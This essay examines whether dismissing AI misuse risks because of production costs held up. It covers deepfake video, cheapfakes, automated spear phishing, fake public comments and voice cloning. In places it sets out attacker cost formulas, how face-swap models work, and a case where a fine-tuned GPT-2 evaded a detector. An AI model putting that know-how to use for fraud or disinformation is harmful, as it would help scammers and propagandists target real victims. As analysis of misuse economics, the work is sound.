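# The track record of dismissing AI misuse risks because production costs are high

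## The argument that a misuse costs too much to matter

The cost argument is the claim that a misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) deserves little concern because it takes too much money, computing power or skilled labour. Researchers, journalists and government agencies have made this argument about fake video, cloned voices, fraudulent email and attacks on software. In the BBC's 2019 article *Fake voices 'help cyber-crooks steal cash'*, the data scientist Alexander Adam said that training the models for a good audio fake "costs thousands of pounds". Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that early in 2024 he faked US President Joe Biden's voice in under 20 minutes for $1. The AI Incident Database reproduces the NBC report.

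Adam was giving a price and did not call the threat small. A good deal of what later readers remember as dismissal was similarly careful, closer to "not yet" or "there are cheaper ways" than to "never". The full argument needs more than a price:

1. The misuse costs at least a certain amount.
2. The attackers in question cannot pay that amount, or would not earn it back, or could get the same result for less.
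3. Both of these facts will last as long as anyone relies on the assessment.
4. So the misuse deserves little concern, as far as those attackers go.

The argument holds if its premises are true. Defenders also have limited budgets, so it makes sense for them to ignore attacks that nobody can afford. But people seldom state the premise that the cost will stay high, which is the one a falling price is most likely to undermine.

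### Three forms of the argument

The simplest form of the argument is that a misuse is too expensive today. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, tested attacks that use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and wrote that some were "still too expensive to scale widely today". They added that the incentive would grow as models got cheaper. Such a claim is refuted by showing that attackers could have achieved the same result, at the same quality, for a sum they could afford at the time. A lower price in a later year doesn't make the original claim false, but it does mean that the claim is out of date and that anyone still relying on it is mistaken.

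One version of this argument is that cheaper methods do the same job. It is usually made about deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered with AI to pass for real recordings. Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019) reported that security experts saw little advantage in deepfakes for propagandists who had simpler forms of disinformation. Tim Hwang, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked in 2020 why a campaign would choose deepfakes over cruder fakes that sometimes work equally well. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) gave "all this effort and cost" as one reason conventional media were often the more straightforward choice, alongside other reasons unrelated to money.

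Cheaper deepfakes do not by themselves refute any of these arguments, because attackers can already use cheapfakes, which are real clips that someone has slowed, cut or mislabelled, and which cost almost nothing to make. Better evidence against the arguments would be attackers choosing deepfakes when they could use either, or a deepfake achieving something that a recaptioned clip could not.

The last form of the argument is "only states can afford it". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came close to it in January 2024, when it judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that more sophisticated uses of AI in hacking were "highly likely to be restricted to" attackers with quality training data, significant expertise and resources. It considered states best placed, but thought established criminal groups would probably gain something too. One well-documented case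 of a small gang or lone hobbyist doing the same thing without state help would refute the strict claim that only states can, if it happened during the period the NCSC's judgement covered, which ran to 2025. The NCSC also allowed a "realistic possibility" that expertise and money would matter less over time. Nine months earlier, in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) had already described targeted attacks on individuals as "once only within the reach of nation-states".

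### What an attacker can afford

For attackers who want money, a short formula covers most of the ground. Say an attacker goes after N targets. A fraction p of the attempts succeed, each success brings in V, each attempt costs c, and the attacker pays a fixed cost F once, for tools and set-up. Then

profit = N(pV − c) − F.

Each extra target adds pV − c to the attacker's expected profit, so a target is worth attacking only if V is at least c/p. The fixed cost F doesn't affect that threshold, but it does affect whether the attack is worth starting, because the attacker needs at least F/(pV − c) targets to recover it. Carlini and colleagues use a similar formula, which multiplies profit per victim by the number of victims and subtracts the cost of finding a software flaw and writing the code to exploit it.

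If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who spends $30 on each attempt must gain $3,000 from each victim to break even. At $0.03 per attempt, the break-even amount falls to $3.

Those round costs are realistic for spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found that doing this by hand took about 34 minutes per target, most of it spent gathering information. That time costs about $20 at the average US wage and $35 at a machine-learning engineer's wage, while the automated version cost about four cents per target. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) had given a lower figure of $10 for 1,000 emails, or one cent per email.

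The 2024 study also gives estimates for the rest of the formula. About 54% of recipients clicked, whether a human expert or the AI had written the email. Nobody has good data on how many clicks turn into money, so the study used the median conversion rate from legitimate marketing, 2.35%, and assumed a successful attack brings in $136. Multiplying the two rates gives a p of about 1.3%, which the formula uses to calculate the break-even number of victims.

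| Who does the work | Cost per target (c) | Success rate (p) | Smallest victim worth attacking (c/p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand, round figures | $30 | 1% | $3,000 |
| Automated, round figures | $0.03 | 1% | $3 |
| Human expert, US wage | $17.29 | 1.27% | about $1,360 |
| Human expert, Russian wage | $2.75 | 1.27% | about $215 |
| AI plus one minute of labour, Russian wage | $0.14 | 1.26% | about $11 |

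At $136 in revenue per success, the human expert loses money at either wage, but the automated attacker does not. The gap at Russian wages is much narrower than the round figures suggest, because cheap human labour had already lowered the barrier considerably. The automated attacker also has a nontrivial fixed cost. Building the study's tool cost an estimated $16,120, so an attacker would have to target about 10,200 people to break even, or about 54,000 at the lowest conversion rate considered.

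However, an attacker doesn't have to build the tool. The NCSC thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, and a buyer has a much lower fixed cost than a developer.

The marketing figure is the weakest number here, and it matters a lot. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) did a similar calculation and found that each success had to earn $13.30 when people wrote the emails and a projected $0.34 when software did everything, but it counted a click as a success. If only one click in 40 leads to money, both thresholds rise 40-fold. Their ratio stays the same, so the relative fall is more reliable than either dollar figure.

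### Why most people escaped targeted attacks

About two billion people used the internet in 2010, many of them carelessly, but only a small fraction were harmed in a given year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley (2010) explained this through the attacker's costs. Doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, but it doubles the cost of a non-scalable attack, because each target takes individual effort.

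Herley's example starts from a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker with the same budget who spent one hour at the minimum wage on each target would reach 386 people. The spammer reached about 900,000 times as many.

To keep up, the targeted attacker has to make up that factor with a higher success rate, richer victims, or both. A higher success rate is not enough on its own. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones 72%, a 4.5-fold improvement. So she also needs richer victims, and has to be able to identify them from outside. Such victims exist because wealth is concentrated, with fewer than 2% of Americans having more than the average. Attacking anyone else is not worth her time. "Non-scalable attacks have to be selective attacks,"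 Herley told the workshop where he presented the paper, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

This is a good cost argument. It explained a fact that the usual advice, to defend against everything, could not. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) made the same point using dogs' names as an example. An attacker who knows the name of a user's dog may occasionally get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

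Automation removes one premise of this argument, that tailoring an attack takes a person's time. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) still listed spear phishing as non-scalable because it uses information about the target. The tool in the 2024 study collected that information automatically, and its profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. Only the value of c in Herley's algebra has to change.

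One can also use the 2016 paper to work out how a lower c affects the choice of victims. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and that the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. She must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among good victims as among everyone else. Mammograms, after decades of work, achieve a ratio of only about 14.5. If the cost of an attempt falls a thousandfold, she needs only one success in 20,000 and can profit by attacking people at random.

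Whether personalised attacks are profitable depends on how much each attempt earns. Four cents per email is far too expensive for ordinary spam. On Herley's figures, personalising a spam campaign would be profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 per message. If the marketing conversion rate is roughly right, automated spear phishing is profitable because each attempt earns far more than a spam email does. The 2010 conclusion still holds for attacks that earn a fraction of a cent per attempt.

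Carlini and colleagues say the change means attackers no longer have to choose between putting a lot of effort into one rich target and launching the same crude attack on millions. They also tested whether a model could find out what a victim would pay for, which is relevant to Herley's condition that a target's value be visible. Given the emails of 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company Enron, but no name to look for, a model identified an employee who was having an affair with a colleague. Processing all the emails this way cost several thousand dollars, too much for an ordinary criminal who didn't know whose mail was worth reading. The researchers expected the price of models this capable to keep falling, and noted that one small model was already better than the original GPT-4 at spotting passwords, at under a hundredth of the price.

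Attacks can be profitable even when the model is unreliable. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model hallucinated a flaw, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that attackers who seek the largest total profit across many victims can tolerate a low success rate, especially as running a model gets cheaper.

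### Production cost and total attack cost

Headline figures are mostly production costs, meaning the money and labour that go into making the fake clip, the email or the exploit (working code that uses a software flaw to do something the owner did not allow). Total attack cost also includes everything else the attacker pays for, such as finding targets, delivering the item and collecting the money. Carpenter's Biden recording cost $1 to produce. Holly Ramer (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Steve Kramer, the political consultant who ordered it for a robocall before the New Hampshire primary, paid $150 for it. Kramer then had to get the calls made.

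Herley argued in 2016 that an attacker's costs include finding viable victims and turning access into money, and thought the second was much harder than it looks. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible one, often without knowing they are part of a fraud. A mule can make one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Because stealing passwords was easy, recruiting mules was the bottleneck that limited how much harm an attacker could do.

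Suppose, for illustration, that collecting the money costs $100 per success. An attacker then breaks even only if a victim yields $100 + c/p, where c is the cost of producing each email and p is the chance that it succeeds. If p is 1%, a thousandfold drop in c, from $30 to $0.03, lowers this threshold only about thirtyfold, from $3,100 to $103. Reducing c further would barely change the threshold.

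V, the value an attacker gains, can also change. Herley argued in 2010 that if money mules are scarce, a larger supply of stolen credentials lowers the value of each one, so making attacks cheaper partly reduces their payoff. For ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, the experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) largely agreed that the payment depends on the victim's finances, backups and insurance, so a more skilful attacker does not collect much more.

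Language models may also make some of these later steps easier. Schneier and Raghavan argued that the real limit on scams is the weeks or months of conversation needed to win a victim's trust, and they expected chatbots to take over that work. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, the host Patrick McKenzie and his guest, a software engineer, agreed that models cut the cost of an elaborate con. Getting the proceeds out is a separate problem, and McKenzie described how banks' controls push scammers towards gift cards and cryptocurrency.

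Attackers who do not want money do not need mules, and for them V is influence, disruption or revenge. They still have budgets. As The New Atlantis observed, state-backed influence operators must get the most influence they can for each dollar. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) analyzes propagandists roughly as the profit formula analyzes thieves. But nobody can reliably put a dollar value on a swayed voter, so the break-even point is much harder to find. Governments that could already afford skilled people gain the least from a lower c.

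### Scoring a dismissal

Whether a dismissal held up depends on whether the cost of the same result fell to what the attackers in question could pay, how long that took from the date of the statement, and whether those attackers then did the dismissed harm to real victims.

The price of a misuse can collapse while the harm stays rare, because something other than price was the bottleneck or because cheapfakes were already good enough. In that case, people who dismissed the risk were right, but for a bad reason. Harm can also occur while the price is still high. McKenzie and Goregaokar discuss a con in which callers persuaded a woman to hand over $50,000 in a shoebox. The con apparently relied entirely on manual labour, and a $50,000 payoff justifies a lot of it. Laboratory results are evidence about cost but not about harm, because volunteers who click a link in a study lose nothing.

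Some well-known dismissals do not belong on the list because they did not rest on cost. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked", arguing that the public already expected them and would not be fooled. In the same debate, Hwang pointed to better detection and to removal by the platforms. Lawfare's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* disputed this optimism. A fall in the price of making deepfakes would not show whether either argument was right.

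The list probably also overrepresents failed dismissals, because they leave victims and news stories, while correct ones leave little to write about. Before the 2020 US election, some experts feared that deepfake videos would be used in disinformation campaigns, but Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model “deepfakes” to democracy*, found that synthetic media had very little impact. The sceptics whose views Axios reported in 2019 were right about that election, but few people quote them for it. Herley's judgment that many attacks were unprofitable gets little attention either, though most internet users never encountered those attacks. A fair count would select dismissals without regard to how they turned out. Working backwards from famous harms finds mostly failures, which makes the cost argument look worse than it has been.

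## 2018 to 2021: deepfake video judged dearer than simple editing

Most deepfake videos from 2018 to 2021 were face swaps, in which software puts one person's face on another person's body in an existing clip. The word comes from the username of a Reddit user who opened a forum in late 2017 for pornographic videos with celebrities' faces. Politicians and journalists soon worried about the effect of deepfakes on elections. Many disinformation specialists worried less, because face swaps took money and skill, and simple video-editing software was enough to mislead people.

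### Making a face swap

Free face-swap programs train a neural network on pictures of two people. A shared encoder compresses a picture of either person's face into a short list of numbers describing its expression, angle and lighting. A separate decoder for each person turns such a list back into a picture of that person's face. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame of the first person and passes the numbers to the second person's decoder, which draws the second person's face with the first person's expression.

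This design accounts for most of the cost. A decoder draws a face well only from angles and in lighting that its training pictures covered, so the maker needs plenty of varied footage of both people. Training takes many passes through thousands of pictures, which is impractical without graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Someone also has to remove bad pictures before training and tidy up the result.

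The Daily Dot (2019) described how Timothy B. Lee, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, put the face of Data, the *Star Trek* android, on Mark Zuckerberg testifying before Congress. Lee collected hours of video and cut it down to nine minutes of Data and seven of Zuckerberg. He used a free program called Faceswap to turn the clips into thousands of face images, then deleted the poor ones by hand, leaving 2,598 of Data and 2,224 of Zuckerberg. He ran the training nonstop for a week on a rented machine with four GPUs. The rental cost $552, and the project took two weeks. The Daily Dot called the result "far from convincing".

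The $552 leaves out Lee's own time. If one of the two weeks was hands-on work, that week was worth about $1,120, twice the computing bill, at the average US wage then of roughly $28 an hour.

Lower-quality fakes were much cheaper. For MIT Technology Review's *Fake America great again*, a reporter made a clip of Senator Ted Cruz with another free program. The training took a few hours on the kind of machine that anyone could rent for a few cents a minute. At three cents a minute, five hours would cost $9. The reporter warned that badly matched clips produce a "nightmarish mishmash of noses, ears, and chins".

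Better deepfakes were much more expensive. Hwang (2020) noted in *Deepfakes*, a paper for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, that researchers had used up to eight GPUs for state-of-the-art work, at a few thousand dollars each. Buying that hardware would have cost more than $20,000. Helmus (2022) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* that the Tom Cruise deepfakes of 2021 took two months of training.

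The price of a deepfake ranged from about $10 to tens of thousands of dollars, depending on how good it had to be and whether the maker rented or bought the equipment. This explains why accounts from February 2020 could disagree. The US Government Accountability Office's *Deepfakes* (2020) described the underlying technology as "widely available at low cost". *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes* (Volkert and Ajder, 2020) found that most of the free tools still required some programming and a powerful GPU, and that their output was too poor for criminals to use effectively.

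### The Tom Hanks fakes

In August 2020 Philip Tully, a data scientist at the security company FireEye, showed fakes of the actor Tom Hanks that cost less than $100 to make, according to ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact* (2020). *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations* (Tully and Foster, 2020) describes still portraits and a voice clip, not a video, so the figure does not show that the price of deepfake video fell 80% in the eight months after Lee's experiment.

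For the portraits, they started from StyleGAN2, an image model that its developers had trained on a large collection of faces and published. They downloaded a few hundred pictures of Hanks, cropped them to the right size and continued training the model on them. The extra training took less than a day on one GPU, after which the model could produce any number of new Hanks portraits. They cloned his voice on an ordinary laptop, without needing a GPU, though they admitted that the speech sounded somewhat robotic.

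The saving came from reusing someone else's work. Tully and Foster estimated that training such a model from scratch could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks or months, while adapting a published one cost "tens of dollars". A research lab had already paid the fixed cost, F in the profit formula. Anyone who quoted the cost of building a model as the cost of making a fake was therefore overestimating what an attacker had to spend, at least for images and audio. Some buyers did not need to build anything, because disreputable marketing and PR firms were increasingly selling ready-made fakes, as Defense One's *Deepfakes Are Getting Better, Easier to Make, and Cheaper* (2020) reported.

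### Why a propagandist would choose cheapfakes

Few of the sceptics relied on price alone. A deepfake is worth making only if its extra effect, compared with a cheapfake, is worth more than its extra cost, which is roughly its full price. A sceptic could therefore argue for the cheapfake because the deepfake is expensive or because it would achieve nothing more, and only the first argument depends on price.

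The best evidence was a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In May 2019 someone slowed down a recording of her so that she appeared impaired, an edit anyone could have made, and the video received more than 2 million views on Facebook. Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018) had quoted a Wired story about a bet by the Yale law researcher Rebecca Crootof, who wagered a cocktail that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of 2018. To count, the deepfake had to pass 2 million views before anyone debunked it, which happens to be the number the Pelosi video later passed.

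Dupuy and Ortutay (2019) gave further examples in an Associated Press report, *Deepfake videos pose a threat, but 'dumbfakes' may be worse*. Sarah Sanders, then White House press secretary, had tweeted a sped-up video in which the CNN reporter Jim Acosta looked more aggressive than he was. An anonymous supporter of President Trump had slowed footage of Joe Biden and spliced two clips so that Biden appeared to say something he hadn't. Others had put wrong dates or places on real footage of unrest. Dupuy and Ortutay considered such videos "a much more immediate worry" than deepfakes.

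Two months later, Paris and Donovan (2019) introduced the term "cheap fakes" for simpler manipulations in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*. They traced decades of audiovisual manipulation and argued that successful deception had never necessarily required advanced technology. The Grugq, a pseudonymous security researcher, similarly argued that cheap fakes were the better tool for shaping opinion. Lorica and Loukides endorsed that view in *A world of DeepFakes* (2019). They also pointed out that a credit card was enough to rent the computing power from Amazon, which suggests that they did not think the price would stop anyone from making deepfakes.

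Camille François of Graphika, a firm that analyses social media manipulation, told Axios that even well-funded disinformation campaigns avoided fakes because "it's not efficient", and preferred to steal or repurpose divisive content. Her example was a campaign that denies a chemical attack by posting a photo of the same area taken before the attack. Such a photo also has an advantage over a deepfake that is unrelated to money. It is real and only its caption is false, so it has none of the face-swap traces that forensic software can look for. Darren Linvill, who studies Russian disinformation at Clemson University, expected deepfakes to be "less of a problem than funny memes".

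Even people who took deepfakes seriously accepted part of this argument. Chesney and Citron, two law professors, had written some of the earliest warnings about deepfakes. After the Pelosi video, they and a co-author wrote that it would be a mistake to think only a deepfake could seriously harm democracy.

### What Hwang expected

Tim Hwang made the comparative argument most carefully in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes?* (2018). He wrote that "propagandists are pragmatists" who want to spread the most disinformation at the lowest cost. He argued that deepfakes were "expensive by comparison" because they needed data, computing power and expertise, and that they offered "little extra advantage". He bet that they would make no significant appearance in the 2020 elections.

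He thought the cost would probably fall, but when he asked whether people should worry more once it had, he answered "I still don't think so". He thought the important question was why people believe and share a false story, and he saw no reason for the method of fabrication to change that. One can disagree with him, but he didn't claim that deepfakes would stay expensive.

Hwang's NATO paper of May 2020 has the same structure. Sceptics might quote his statement that the benefit to a disinformation campaign "does not yet sufficiently outweigh the costs", but a few paragraphs later he wrote that this balance "will likely change". Building a good model takes expertise, but the finished model is a small piece of software that people can copy and put into an app. He showed that this had already happened with face swaps. The 2017 Reddit forum led to FakeApp, a program for people without technical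 training. When FakeApp was no longer available, the free programs Faceswap and DeepFaceLab replaced it, and in 2019 the Chinese company Momo released Zao, a face-swap app for consumers. Hwang expected other deepfake techniques to follow the same path, and was surprised that propagandists had not used the technology more.

In a CSET paper also published in 2020, Hwang likewise forecast that crude deepfakes would become a commodity. He thought defenders could still keep them "largely at bay" because detectors are trained on examples, and a popular app produces thousands of fakes with the same telltale flaws. But a campaign that builds its own model and saves the result for a crucial moment gives researchers no examples to use. He concluded that a small number of tailored fakes from sophisticated actors posed the greater threat, though the need to avoid attribution, the time needed to train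 a model and the supply of footage would limit those too.

That conclusion assumes that a tailored fake, which detectors miss, costs much more to make than a commodity fake, which they catch. Tully and Foster's experiments with text suggest that the gap was narrow. They adapted GPT-2, a free language model, to write like the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory", in a few hours on one GPU. A detector that identified GPT-2's ordinary output with over 97% accuracy was only about 78% accurate on the adapted version. If the same holds for video, evading a detector may require only a cheap adjustment to a published model, which far more people could make than the well-resourced campaigns Hwang had in mind. The test used short posts, which are harder to classify than longer text, so it's weak evidence about video.

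Hwang's recommendations were also partly about cost. He proposed "radioactive" training data, public datasets with hidden marks that carry over into anything a model trained on them produces. Marked data would make detection cheaper for defenders and force serious attackers to collect their own footage.

### The reply of May 2020

Robert Chesney, Danielle Citron and the forensics researcher Hany Farid answered Hwang and Keir Giles in Lawfare that same month. Their reply was mostly about harm rather than cost. They described what happened to Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist. A deepfake sex video of her appeared in April 2018 and, by their account, was on more than half of India's mobile phones within 48 hours. Strangers sent her death and rape threats and published her address, and she stopped writing for months. They also warned of the "liar's dividend", the benefit liars get when public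 awareness of fakes lets them dismiss a real recording as fake. They doubted that detectors would get ahead of deepfakes, and pointed out that platforms' bans work slowly and imperfectly.

Only two of their points were about cost. They expected the technology to come quickly within reach of "an ever-widening circle of users—and abusers", but Hwang had said much the same. They also asked whether detection would be affordable on the scale required. This was a better objection, because Hwang was relying on detection to contain the cheap fakes he agreed were coming, and a detector helps little if newsrooms and small platforms can't afford it.

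They answered the cheapfake comparison without mentioning price, arguing that if crude and quickly debunked fakes did so much damage, more believable ones should do more. This doesn't quite follow. Farid himself had told the Associated Press that people could easily find the original Pelosi clips and still believed the slowed version. If viewers accept a fake because it suits them, better quality may add little. The argument is more persuasive where the image itself does the harm, as with Ayyub, because slowing or recaptioning a speech would not have had the same effect.

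The cost argument was also weakest for sexual deepfakes, because free tools were good enough for people who wanted to degrade women, though not for people who wanted to defraud a company or swing an election. Deeptrace, an Amsterdam start-up that tracked deepfakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. Chesney, Citron and Farid cited the company's finding that 96% of them were sex videos. Volkert and Ajder found thousands of members on the associated forums, who saved each other much of the work by sharing trained models and sets of face pictures. But they found only one notable seller of deepfakes across more than 200 dark-web marketplaces, forums and channels. They concluded that demand for criminal deepfakes other than pornography was low, and that older techniques were probably more viable "at this time".

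### Loukides changes his mind

In May 2021, Loukides (2021) publicly reconsidered an argument he had made with Lorica, that it made little tactical sense to spend money on AI when simple fakes fooled people in bulk. In *DeepCheapFakes*, he saw "an obvious problem with that argument" and asked, "What happens when deep fakes become cheap fakes?"

His examples were text rather than video. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on ending its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received 22 million. Large internet providers had funded a campaign that generated nearly 8.5 million fake ones, at a cost of $8.2 million according to the New York Attorney General's office. Loukides worked out what GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, would have charged for the same number:

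1. OpenAI's plan cost $400 a month for 10 million tokens (pieces of words), or $0.00004 per token.
2. A token is about four characters and an average English word about five, so a word takes 1.25 tokens and costs $0.00005.
3. A 20-word comment costs $0.001, a tenth of a cent.
4. For 8.5 million comments, the bill is $8,500.

The arithmetic is correct. The total is about 212 million tokens, or 21 months of the plan's allowance, so a customer in a hurry would have needed a larger plan. Loukides left out the spaces between words, and counting them raises the bill to about $10,200 but doesn't affect his point. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *What happens when deepfakes become cheap?*, a reader suspected that the price was already out of date.

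The comparison with $8.2 million, which suggests that the cost fell almost a thousandfold, is less sound because the two figures measure different things. The $8,500 covers only the production of the text. The providers' $8.2 million, or 96 cents per comment, was closer to the total cost of an attack. As Loukides noted, they had hired commercial "lead generators", not writers. GPT-3 would not have supplied the names of real people that many of the comments carried. Those people had not consented, and somebody had faked the consent records.

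Another case in the same article suggests an even smaller saving. A 19-year-old generated 7.7 million further comments, and Loukides was sure that the teenager had neither written them personally nor had the money to pay anyone else to. So in 2017, three years before GPT-3, a person with almost no money could already produce millions of fake comments. A language model could still add variety. Tully and Foster had observed that influence campaigns often post identical text many times, and they expected synthetic text to remove the need for that.

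Loukides's more general point was about scale, and it doesn't depend on the $8.2 million. One or two doctored photos, or a few dozen posts, are simplest to make by hand. For a few hundred posts, people can be hired online. Somewhere beyond that the machine becomes cheaper, because it has a fixed price and a tiny cost per item. If a freelancer charges 10 cents per comment, the $400 plan pays for itself after about 4,000 comments. A customer's calculation doesn't include the $12 million that OpenAI had reportedly spent on training GPT-3, a figure Loukides thought was an underestimate. He compared the model to a microprocessor, where the first one costs billions of dollars and the rest cost pennies.

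As a defence, he considered checking the supposed author instead of the text, since a new account with no history, or a "reporter" who has never published anything, is easy to spot. But he suspected that software would become able to fake a history too, and noted that checking a false claim takes far more work than generating one. He gave no price for video. His article showed why the cheapfake argument would stop holding once machine-made fakes became cheaper, and that this had happened, or nearly happened, for text.

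### The elections of 2018 and 2020

The sceptics' forecasts were accurate. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected the 2018 US midterms. In September 2020, Hwang and Watts wrote in *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare* that deepfakes were not playing a major role in that year's campaign. They noted that a leading Republican congressman and the White House social media director had both shared crudely edited videos of Biden on the same day. An article on CSET's website described deepfakes' role as "little more than a cameo". Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021) agreed, and gave the example of a viral video that seemed to show Biden wearing a wire in a debate, which was in fact a crease in his shirt.

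It is harder to say whether they were right for the reasons they gave. Price alone cannot explain why governments held back. The internet providers had spent $8.2 million on fake comments, and a state that cared about an American election could have afforded $552, or eight GPUs. For attackers like that, the argument depends on cheapfakes working well enough to make deepfakes unnecessary. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* also suggests they did, citing an NPR report that cheapfakes were effective enough to keep deepfakes largely out of the 2020 race. But poor quality, fear of exposure and the platforms' new rules would all have had the same result, and the absence of deepfakes doesn't show which of these was responsible.

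Synthetic photographs became free before synthetic video did, which allows a test of Hwang's view that propagandists choose their tools pragmatically. The website thispersondoesnotexist.com gave anyone a realistic portrait of a person who had never lived. By August 2020, Tully and Foster were frequently finding such portraits on fake accounts, including large pro-China networks that posted about the Hong Kong protests and COVID-19. The operators of one pro-Cuban network had not fully cropped out the website's label saying that the picture was artificial. The use of these portraits supports Hwang's view. It also suggests that propagandists' reluctance to use deepfake video in 2020 was conditional and might not survive a large drop in price.

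Writers differed widely in how far they allowed for such a drop in cost. Hwang expected it in all his papers. Poynter (2018) forecast that deepfakes would remain a tool for states and other well-resourced actors, but only in "the near-term". Linvill's remark about memes had no time limit, and neither did the version of the argument that Loukides gave up. Later writers sometimes repeated the cost without the forecast that it would fall. In an article written after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, The New Atlantis quoted Hwang's 2020 work on pragmatic propagandists. It then explained, in the present tense, that deepfakes were "too hard and too expensive" because they took thousands of dollars of processors and weeks of training. Hwang had described those conditions in 2020 and had said they would change.

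People who worried about deepfakes could also overlook their price. In August 2026 a writer for The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, reread a 2019 warning about deepfakes and thought it had held up well, except that it had not mentioned how cheap and easy deepfakes would become.

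## 2019 to 2026: voice cloning becomes cheap

In July 2019 the BBC reported that the security company Symantec had seen three frauds involving what seemed to be deepfaked audio. In each, someone used a chief executive's voice to talk a senior financial controller into transferring cash. Symantec's chief technology officer, Hugh Thompson, said earnings calls, speeches and media appearances gave criminals plenty of audio to train a voice model on. The callers had used background noise to hide the least convincing syllables.

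Alexander Adam's estimate of "thousands of pounds" comes from the same article. Adam, who worked for the AI company Faculty, said that training took a lot of computing power, and that it took a long time because people are sensitive to a wide range of sound frequencies and notice small faults. A model also typically needed hours of good-quality audio to capture the rhythm and intonation of one person's speech.

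Adam gave this price while commenting on thefts that Symantec thought had already happened, and he wasn't dismissing the danger. Using his figure to dismiss the threat to companies would have been wrong even then, because a few thousand pounds for a voice was small compared with what phone fraud could bring in. Marie-Christine Kragh of the insurer Euler Hermes told Tech Monitor that 65 phone frauds between 2016 and 2019 had cost €165 million, or about €2.5 million each.

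The price protected ordinary families more than companies. If a criminal has to train a new model for every person he imitates, the price of training is part of c, the cost of each attempt in the profit formula. Suppose training costs £3,000 and one call in ten succeeds. Each success then has to bring in £30,000 to cover the training. A company can lose that much in a single transfer, but most people could not send it to a relative in a hurry.

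### From one model per speaker to one model for everyone

Speech software of that period learned from clean studio recordings, either dozens of hours of one speaker or hundreds of hours of many. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that quality dropped sharply when the software imitated someone who was not in its training data. To address this, developers could retrain the model on the new speaker or add a second network that summarised the speaker's voice for the model to follow. Two papers from 2018, a year before Adam's estimate, had reported good results from three seconds of speech, but only for speakers like those in the training data.

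Voice-cloning programs that outsiders could use improved unevenly. In July 2019, according to Tech Monitor, Israeli researchers warned of one that needed about 20 minutes of recordings. The company Descript later claimed to need only a couple of minutes, and some free programs needed only seconds, though the Carnegie research fellow Jon Bateman called their output "very artificial sounding". *Beware* (Alsever, 2021) still gave the requirement as 45 minutes. The required recording time doesn't fall steadily because it depends on the program and on how good the copy has to be.

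Fraudsters may not have needed the quality Adam had in mind. "You don't have to get to a perfect level of verisimilitude," Bateman said, because scammers use time pressure and emotion to keep victims from noticing flaws. An ordinary phone line also removes much of the frequency range that helps listeners hear those flaws. A rougher copy, such as Tully and Foster's 2020 clone of Tom Hanks's voice, cost far less than thousands of pounds.

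Microsoft's VALL-E, which Wang and colleagues described in January 2023, could copy a voice from a three-second recording without being retrained. An existing compression program divides the recording into 75 frames per second and describes each frame with eight codes, each from a list of 1,024, so three seconds of speech becomes 1,800 codes. VALL-E uses these codes and the speech sounds of the new words to predict the codes that should come next, much as a chatbot predicts text. One network predicts the first code in each frame, which carries much of the speaker's identity, and a second predicts the other seven, which add finer detail. The compression program then turns the predicted codes back into sound. Because the model is continuing the recording, it keeps the speaker's voice and often the emotion and room acoustics.

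VALL-E could do this for new speakers because Microsoft had trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people. Earlier systems had used 600 hours at most. Many of the recordings were noisy, and the transcripts, produced by speech recognition software, contained errors. On one standard test set, listeners rated VALL-E's similarity to the speaker 0.93 points higher than the best earlier system's, and its naturalness 0.12 points higher. On another, the similarity gain was only 0.11 points, but listeners found the synthetic speech about as natural as the real recordings.

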